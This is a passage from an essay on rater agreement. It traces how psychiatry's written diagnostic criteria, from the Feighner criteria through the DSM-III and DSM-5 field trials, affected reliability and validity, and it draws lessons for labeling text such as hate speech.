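This objection is correct, but it applies only to the last step. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues recommend keeping individual predictions until then and combining them in whatever way suits the application. In the previous section's example, 30% of raters would call the contested posts hateful. A platform that removes a post when 25% of raters object would remove all of them, while one that requires 50% would keep them all up. A jury of 12 would keep the posts up with five strict jurors and remove them with seven. The labels don't determine which threshold or jury is right.

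A platform can avoid a single answer for everyone by letting users set their own filters, and a chatbot can ask what the user wants. But most people will probably keep the default setting, so the company's choice still matters. Sending uncertain posts to a human reviewer only moves the decision to that reviewer, who needs a rule or discretion.

Postponing the choice still has advantages. The same labels can serve a children's forum and a political debate site, and a company can change its threshold without relabeling everything. Majority voting always sets the threshold at half of whoever the project happened to recruit, and few people notice that anyone chose it. If a platform instead publishes a rule such as "we remove a comment if 40% of this panel finds it hateful", its users can challenge both the 40% and the membership of the panel.

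## Psychiatry's written criteria: agreement and validity

Since 1980, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the handbook of American psychiatry, has listed the symptoms of each disorder and specified how many a patient must have for a diagnosis. The psychiatrists who wrote it expected clinicians to agree more often as a result, and hoped that agreement would lead to a better understanding of mental illness. Researchers have repeatedly tested both expectations.

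### Schizophrenia in New York and London

By the early 1960s, American mental hospitals were diagnosing schizophrenia far more often than British ones, which diagnosed more manic-depressive illness. To find out whether the difference lay in the patients or the psychiatrists, researchers on the US–UK Diagnostic Project interviewed hospital patients, examined case records, and showed videotaped interviews with eight patients to large audiences of psychiatrists in both countries.

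The audiences disagreed sharply about some of the patients, although they had watched the same tape. American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia in some cases that their British colleagues called depression, and in many that they called mania, neurosis or personality disorder. The researchers concluded that the gap in the hospital statistics arose because psychiatrists in the two countries were using different criteria.

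*A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974) used kappa to recalculate agreement in six earlier studies. The values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 and averaged 0.52, according to *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM* (Kirk and Kutchins, 1994). Spitzer and Fleiss judged agreement satisfactory for only three of 18 categories (mental deficiency, organic brain syndrome and alcoholism), no better than fair for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for the rest.

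Kirk and Kutchins point out that the verdicts did not follow from the numbers, since a kappa of 0.60 fell within the range of all three. Robert Spitzer also had a reason to stress the problem, because he was developing a remedy and was about to lead the committee that wrote the next edition of the DSM. Still, an average of 0.52 is mediocre by most conventions, and the videotapes had shown how much a diagnosis could depend on who made it.

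### The Feighner criteria and DSM-III

The remedy came from Washington University in St. Louis. In the mid-1950s, psychoanalysts ran nearly every American psychiatry department and generally thought little of diagnosis, but the St. Louis department treated it as central. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, a history written partly by psychiatrists who were there, traces the criteria to a review of the research on diagnosis that a trainee, John Feighner, proposed in 1967. He and five colleagues, led by Eli Robins, met for about nine months, and the review became a new set of rules for diagnosing 14 disorders, which they published in 1972.

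Rules like these, which list observable symptoms and the number required for a diagnosis, are called operational criteria. For depression, the St. Louis group started from a 1957 study by Cassidy and colleagues, which required low mood and six of ten other symptoms. When someone asked Cassidy years later why he had chosen six, he replied, "It sounded about right." The group dropped constipation, because most constipated people are not depressed, and added guilt. They required five of eight symptoms for a definite diagnosis, apparently without testing whether five was the right number.

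Spitzer then worked with Robins and the psychologist Jean Endicott to expand the rules into the Research Diagnostic Criteria. Spitzer (1989), in *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry*, recalled that these criteria produced considerably better agreement than earlier studies had found. He persuaded the committee for DSM-III, the third edition, to adopt operational criteria throughout, although one member objected that they should be used only for research. The manual appeared in 1980 with criteria for nearly all of its 200 or more disorders. The World Health Organization later included similar criteria in ICD-10, the tenth edition of its *International Classification of Diseases*.

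### Five of nine symptoms

Major depression is a good example of how the criteria work. Under DSM-5, published in 2013, a clinician checks for nine symptoms:

- low mood
- loss of interest or pleasure
- a change in weight or appetite
- disturbed sleep
- agitation or slowed movement
- fatigue
- feelings of worthlessness or guilt
- poor concentration or indecisiveness
- thoughts of death or suicide

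The patient must have at least five of these symptoms within the same two weeks, including at least one core symptom (low mood, or loss of interest or pleasure). The clinician must also confirm that the symptoms cause real distress or difficulty and rule out certain other causes.

A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including at least one of two core symptoms. Of the 256 combinations of five or more symptoms, 29 include neither core symptom, which leaves 227 that qualify. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (Montero-Espinoza, 2025) cites this figure as an example of how different two people with the same diagnosis can be. For example, two patients might share only fatigue, while one also has low mood, weight loss, insomnia and agitation, and the other has loss of interest, guilt, indecisiveness and suicidal thoughts.

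The rule removes one source of disagreement, because two clinicians who find the same symptoms should reach the same diagnosis. But they still have to judge each symptom, and near the threshold a single judgment can decide the diagnosis. Suppose a patient clearly has four symptoms, including low mood, and clearly lacks four others. Each clinician independently has a 50% chance of counting the patient's poor sleep as the fifth. They will agree about the other eight symptoms but reach the same diagnosis only half the time.

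### The DSM-III field trials

Spitzer and two colleagues reported the first tests of the new manual in *DSM-III field trials* (1979). For the main psychiatric disorders in 281 adult patients, the overall kappa was 0.78 when two clinicians attended the same interview and 0.66 when they interviewed the patient separately. Clinicians at a joint interview hear the same answers, so they can disagree only about how to interpret them. In separate interviews, they may also ask different questions, and the patient may answer differently on another day. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to diagnostic agreement when a patient sees a new doctor.

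*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.72 for the DSM-III trials. This figure comes from the manual, which appeared a year after the first report and also covered a second phase of testing. The figure probably describes the second phase.

All three figures are well above the earlier average of 0.52, but the comparison is weak. Clinicians chose which patients to include, and the organizers trusted them not to confer. Kirk and Kutchins add that the trials measured agreement on broad classes of disorder, so two clinicians counted as agreeing if one diagnosed a paranoid personality disorder and the other a narcissistic one. Six of the 13 kappas for children in the first phase were a perfect 1.0, but each came from four patients or fewer.

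Nobody compared DSM-III directly with the previous edition. Spitzer and his colleagues credited the improvement to the criteria and to other changes, including a reorganized classification and fuller descriptions of each disorder. The trials can't show how much each change contributed.

A later study of the revised manual, DSM-III-R, used highly trained interviewers at seven sites, who followed a structured interview, which gives the clinician a set of questions to ask. According to Kirk and Kutchins, kappa averaged 0.61 among 390 psychiatric patients and 0.37 among 202 other people. They conclude that agreement had hardly improved in three decades. That seems a little harsh, because kappa tends to be low when a disorder is rare, as most are outside a clinic. A review, *Reliability of the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-III-R*, found that the same interview gave highly reliable diagnoses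 for most disorders. But Kirk and Kutchins are right that good results from trained researchers are weak evidence of agreement among ordinary clinicians, who seldom use such interviews.

### The DSM-5 field trials

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports the next big test, which was much stricter and took place at 11 academic centers. The researchers randomly assigned two clinicians to each patient and withheld any earlier diagnosis from both. The clinicians interviewed the patient on separate occasions in their usual way, then went through the criteria on a computerized checklist. Unlike many earlier trials, this one did not exclude patients with several disorders or an unclear condition.

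The table uses kappas compiled by Boberg and colleagues. The two earlier columns group depression and mania together.

| | Studies re-analyzed in 1974 | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Depression and mania | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.28 (major depression), 0.56 (bipolar I) |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 (generalized anxiety) |

A kappa of 0.28 is very low for a diagnosis as common as major depression. Suppose each of two clinicians diagnoses it in 30% of patients. If one diagnoses it in a particular patient, the chance that the other will too is 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70, or about 50%. Agreement was far higher for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), with a kappa of 0.67, and for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, with a kappa of 0.78.

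The new edition's wording can't explain the result for depression, because the criteria for depression had not changed. The researchers mainly blame comorbidity, having more than one disorder at once. One clinician might diagnose a veteran with PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They would agree only on PTSD.

DSM-III had limited this problem with priority rules. For example, a diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression ruled out a separate diagnosis of generalized anxiety. Later editions dropped many of these rules after a large population survey showed how much clinical information they concealed. The old rules probably made agreement easier, partly because clinicians had fewer diagnoses to disagree about.

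In Psychiatric News (2012), David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, also suggested that depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so the two clinicians may have seen the patient in different states. This may explain part of the disagreement, but patients' own ratings were steadier. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the trials, reports that adults who rated their depression twice gave scores that correlated above 0.6. The editorial puts more weight on the breadth of the diagnosis, which covers both gravely disabled patients and many people who never seek treatment. Kappa for adult depression also varied by site, from 0.13 to 0.42, although the clinicians used the same criteria.

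### A lower standard for kappa

Psychiatrists also changed what counts as good agreement. In the 1970s, Spitzer and Fleiss considered only kappas above about 0.7 satisfactory. The DSM-5 team called 0.60 to 0.79 "very good", 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable". Agreement was good or very good on this scale for 14 of the 23 diagnoses with usable results, but only major neurocognitive disorder would have met the older standard.

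The DSM-5 team had proposed its standards before the results came out. It argued that other doctors do no better, citing kappas of 0.36 to 0.60 for spotting anemia by looking at the inside of the eyelid, and 0.07 to 0.26 for pelvic examinations. Spitzer and others replied that the researchers behind one of the medical comparisons had called their own agreement poor. It was fair to point out that psychiatry isn't unusually bad, but that doesn't make its diagnoses more useful to patients.

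### How clinicians diagnose in practice

Boberg and colleagues tested agreement on a much larger scale, with 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor was randomly assigned two of nine written cases and chose a diagnosis for each from a list of 30 ICD-10 disorders. The researchers had made sure each case met the criteria for a particular disorder, which they used as the reference diagnosis.

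Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance, which gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48. Agreement did not differ significantly between qualified psychiatrists (alpha 0.50) and trainees (0.45), or with years of experience.

Overall, 66% of diagnoses matched the reference, but the rate varied widely between cases. It was 94% for bipolar disorder, 92% for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and between 37% and 54% for the three cases of schizophrenia. In one of these three, more doctors chose OCD (41%) than schizophrenia (37%). The researchers think many doctors focused on the obsessive symptoms and gave too little weight to the psychotic ones, which should have taken priority under ICD-10. The match rate averaged about 84% for the five cases outside the schizophrenia spectrum and 43% for the four within it, so a different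 mix of cases would have changed the overall rate considerably.

The researchers did not ask the doctors to go through the criteria step by step, so the study tested ordinary diagnostic practice rather than the criteria themselves. Doctors who had checked each criterion might have agreed much more. But that higher agreement would be of limited help to patients if clinicians don't normally check the criteria.

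*Operational criteria application does not change clinicians’ opinion on the diagnosis* (Rocha Neto, Lessa and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 17 trainee psychiatrists at a teaching hospital in Rio de Janeiro rechecked 85 of their own diagnoses against the ICD-10 criteria. The trainees had made these diagnoses in the usual way, by comparing each patient with a mental picture of the typical case.

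The trainees changed 29.4% of the diagnoses, despite the paper's title. The title refers to a statistical test that found no significant change in the number of patients in each diagnostic group, but that test can miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out. The researchers report that 20.2% of the diagnoses changed in ways that could affect treatment, although their table implies about 17%. Seven of the 12 patients originally diagnosed with depression moved to another group, compared with one of the 20 with a disorder in the schizophrenia group. Because the trainees were reviewing their own work, the study can't show whether two clinicians who both checked the criteria would have agreed.

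*Variability in clinical diagnoses during the ICD-8 and ICD-10 era* (Nordgaard, Jessen and colleagues, 2016) compared discharge diagnoses from five psychiatric departments in Copenhagen, using about 50,000 patients from each of two periods. In 1980–1985, the departments used ICD-8, which had no operational criteria. In 2001–2010, they used the research criteria of ICD-10. Since the departments served similar populations, their diagnoses should have become more alike if the criteria had standardized diagnosis.

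Diagnosis rates did not become more similar across departments after the move to written criteria. The share of patients diagnosed with depression or bipolar disorder ranged from 12% to 20% across departments in the first period and from 20% to 35% in the second. In the second period, one department diagnosed schizotypal disorder in 7.6% of its patients, compared with 1.4% to 2.6% in the others. That department's senior psychiatrists had trained under the doctor who introduced the diagnosis to Denmark in the 1970s. The comparison is indirect, because the number of hospital beds more than halved between the periods and the departments may have admitted different kinds of patients. Still, local teaching seems to have influenced the doctors more than the move to written criteria did.

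### The reliability ceiling on validity

Spitzer and Fleiss wrote that a reliable system may not be valid, but an unreliable one must be invalid. The mathematics supports a milder version of the second claim. Suppose a diagnosis X combines T, what clinicians would conclude on average, with a random error that differs from one clinician to the next. Reliability is the share of the variation in X that comes from T. The random errors have nothing to do with any outcome Y, such as recovery on a particular drug, so they can only dilute the correlation:

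correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T, Y) × √reliability

No correlation can exceed 1, so the correlation between a diagnosis and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the diagnosis's reliability. Kappa can be used as the reliability because, for a yes-or-no diagnosis, it equals the correlation between two clinicians' verdicts when both make the diagnosis equally often.

| Diagnosis in the DSM-5 trials | Kappa | Highest possible correlation with an outcome |
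|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Generalized anxiety | 0.20 | 0.45 |

A single clinician's diagnosis of depression can therefore still predict something, though not very well. If three clinicians judged each patient independently, averaging their judgments would raise the reliability to about 0.54 and the ceiling to about 0.73.

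A diagnosis needs some reliability to be valid, but a new rule can raise reliability while lowering validity. Suppose an old diagnosis has a reliability of 0.4, and T, the average diagnosis many clinicians would give the same patient, correlates with the outcome at 0.8. A single clinician's diagnosis then correlates with the outcome at 0.8 × √0.4, or about 0.51. A stricter rule leaves out an important symptom that is hard to judge. Clinicians now agree far more often, and reliability rises to 0.9, but the correlation between T and the outcome falls to 0.4. A single clinician's diagnosis then correlates with the outcome at only 0.4 × √0.9, or about 0.38.

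### Checking a diagnosis against outcomes

The St. Louis psychiatrists knew that agreement wasn't enough. In 1970, Robins and Samuel Guze proposed several ways to test whether a diagnosis picks out a real illness, now known as validators. As Kirmayer and Crafa (2014), in *What kind of science for psychiatry?*, summarize them, patients with the same disorder should:

- show a consistent pattern of symptoms
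- have similar results on laboratory tests
- have relatives with the same disorder more often than other people do
- have a similar course of illness over time
- be distinguishable from patients with other disorders

Psychiatrists later added response to treatment as a test of a diagnosis's validity. This was the most practical test for patients, because lithium helped people with manic-depressive illness while other drugs suited schizophrenia. In the 1960s, an American given the wrong diagnosis could miss an effective treatment.

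Some early results were encouraging. Among patients who met an early version of the criteria for hysteria, 90% still had the diagnosis six to eight years later. For alcoholism, the figure was 74% after eight or nine years. A stable diagnosis isn't necessarily valid, but it would have been a bad sign if most patients had moved to another category.

Later evidence disappointingly suggested that the DSM's boundaries often fail to separate distinct illnesses, though this doesn't make the diagnoses useless. Kirmayer and Crafa report that no biological marker was specific enough for clinical use, and that most genes linked to mental illness slightly raise the risk of many different disorders. Treatments also worked across categories. Antidepressants, for example, help with panic disorder and OCD as well as depression. Montero-Espinoza cites an estimate that about 45% of people with one DSM diagnosis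 also meet the criteria for another.

### Whether validity paid for reliability

Kirmayer and Crafa describe a growing concern that psychiatrists sacrificed validity to gain reliability. Some decisions behind the Feighner criteria fit this description. An earlier list of signs for antisocial personality disorder had included a lack of guilt, which many clinicians would consider central to the condition, but the St. Louis group left it out because they thought it too hard to judge reliably. Robins also distrusted "flat affect", the dulled emotional expression of some people with schizophrenia, because he thought it was mostly an impression formed by some examiners.

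These omissions may have been right, because a sign that only some clinicians can see may predict very little. The St. Louis group also used outcomes when it had them. It added running away from home to the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, and follow-up data showed that this helped distinguish people whose diagnosis was later confirmed from those whose was not.

The charge is also difficult to test, since there is little evidence that the vaguer diagnoses before 1980 were more valid. For depression, it may even overstate how much reliability the criteria added. A kappa of 0.28 suggests that diagnoses by ordinary clinicians were much less reliable than the early trials had led people to expect, whatever the effect on validity.

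### Reification and the NIMH's criticism

A more serious problem after the criteria spread was reification, which means treating a category that people invented as a thing that exists in nature. Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), argued in 2010 that this had happened to the DSM, and that its categories had become an "epistemic prison" for researchers.

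Funding agencies often expected studies to use DSM categories, so a researcher looking for the causes of depression would recruit people who met the threshold and compare them with people who didn't. Such a study can find average differences between the groups, but it is poorly suited to showing whether "depression" covers three separate illnesses or whether people with four symptoms have the same illness as people with five. Each new finding about major depression also made the category look more established, so a cutoff similar to one that had "sounded about right" in 1957 came to look like the boundary between illness and health.

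Shortly before DSM-5 appeared in 2013, Thomas Insel, then the NIMH's director, publicly criticized the manual for its lack of validity and said the institute would move its research away from DSM categories. The NIMH had already begun building an alternative, the Research Domain Criteria. The initial version covered five broad areas of mental functioning: responses to threat and loss, responses to reward, thinking, social behavior, and arousal. Researchers study each area at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behavior and self-reports. A study can, for example, include anyone who has trouble feeling pleasure, whatever their diagnosis.

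Kirmayer and Crafa welcome this freedom from fixed categories but consider the framework too narrow, because it assumes that mental disorders are essentially disorders of brain circuits and gives too little weight to social causes. They also note that leading experts chose the framework's areas at roundtable discussions, much as committees had chosen the DSM's categories.

Montero-Espinoza finds a similar problem in the symptoms. Researchers who abandon the DSM's categories usually keep its symptoms, such as anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure. But the same person can count as having anhedonia on one questionnaire and not on another. The designers of one widely known set of scales tried to exclude the kind of anhedonia found in depression. A researcher who uses those scales to study pleasure across all diagnoses therefore unintentionally keeps one of the old boundaries between diagnoses.

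### The case for shared criteria

The main defense of operational criteria is that they gave researchers a common language. One psychiatrist from the St. Louis department recalled, "We were now all speaking the same language!" Before 1972, two teams could both study depression but use the term for quite different patients. With shared criteria, one team could repeat another's study, and readers could tell which patients the results applied to. By July 2009, other publications had cited the Feighner paper 4,731 times.

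Explicit criteria are also easier to correct. Critics can count the 227 combinations because the rule is written down, whereas the descriptions in the earlier manual were too vague for a similar count. The St. Louis group called its criteria tentative and expected new data to change them. Some changes followed, including the removal of many of DSM-III's priority rules.

This is a good defense of writing the criteria down, but a weaker defense of how psychiatrists have used them since. The core of the depression criteria has changed little in half a century, despite the evidence against it. The criteria were useful because they made studies comparable, but that also became a reason not to correct them, since so much research relied on the definition that changing it would have made new studies harder to compare with old ones.

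### What carries over to labeling

Agreement in text labeling, as in psychiatric diagnosis, depends on the test conditions as well as the written criteria. In the Twitter experiment by Röttger and colleagues, raters with detailed criteria happened to reach the same kappa, 0.78, as clinicians in the DSM-III joint interviews. In both cases, everyone judged identical material. Kappa fell to 0.66 when clinicians held separate interviews, so agreement on text labels may also be lower when raters see different amounts of context.

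People may also know a rule without applying it step by step, as the doctors in the 2026 study probably did. To benefit from detailed guidelines, a project has to check that raters use them, for instance by having raters record which rule they applied. The reliability ceiling also applies to labels used to predict something else. Reification is also a risk, since a definition of hate speech that a small team wrote for one dataset can become the standard by which others judge their models.

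The biggest difference is how people can find out that a category is wrong. A psychiatrist can follow patients for years and see who recovers, who relapses and which drugs help. Psychiatry has made disappointing use of these checks, but they did expose the weaknesses of the DSM. Some labels can be checked in similar ways. Investigators can establish whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, and a tenant can report whether an email got the boiler repaired.

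A value judgment may have no such check. If strict and lenient raters disagree about whether a post is hateful, no later event will show which of them was right. A researcher could usefully measure whether such posts drive people off a forum, but someone would still have to decide whether that effect makes a post hateful, or how heavily to weigh it against free speech. Surveys can show how many people share the strict view, and the people who wrote a policy can say which view they intended, but neither shows which view is better.

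Early editions of the DSM listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Clinicians could have agreed perfectly about which patients were gay, and followed them for decades, without learning whether being gay was an illness. The American Psychiatric Association voted to remove the diagnosis in 1973, after gay activists challenged the judgment behind it.
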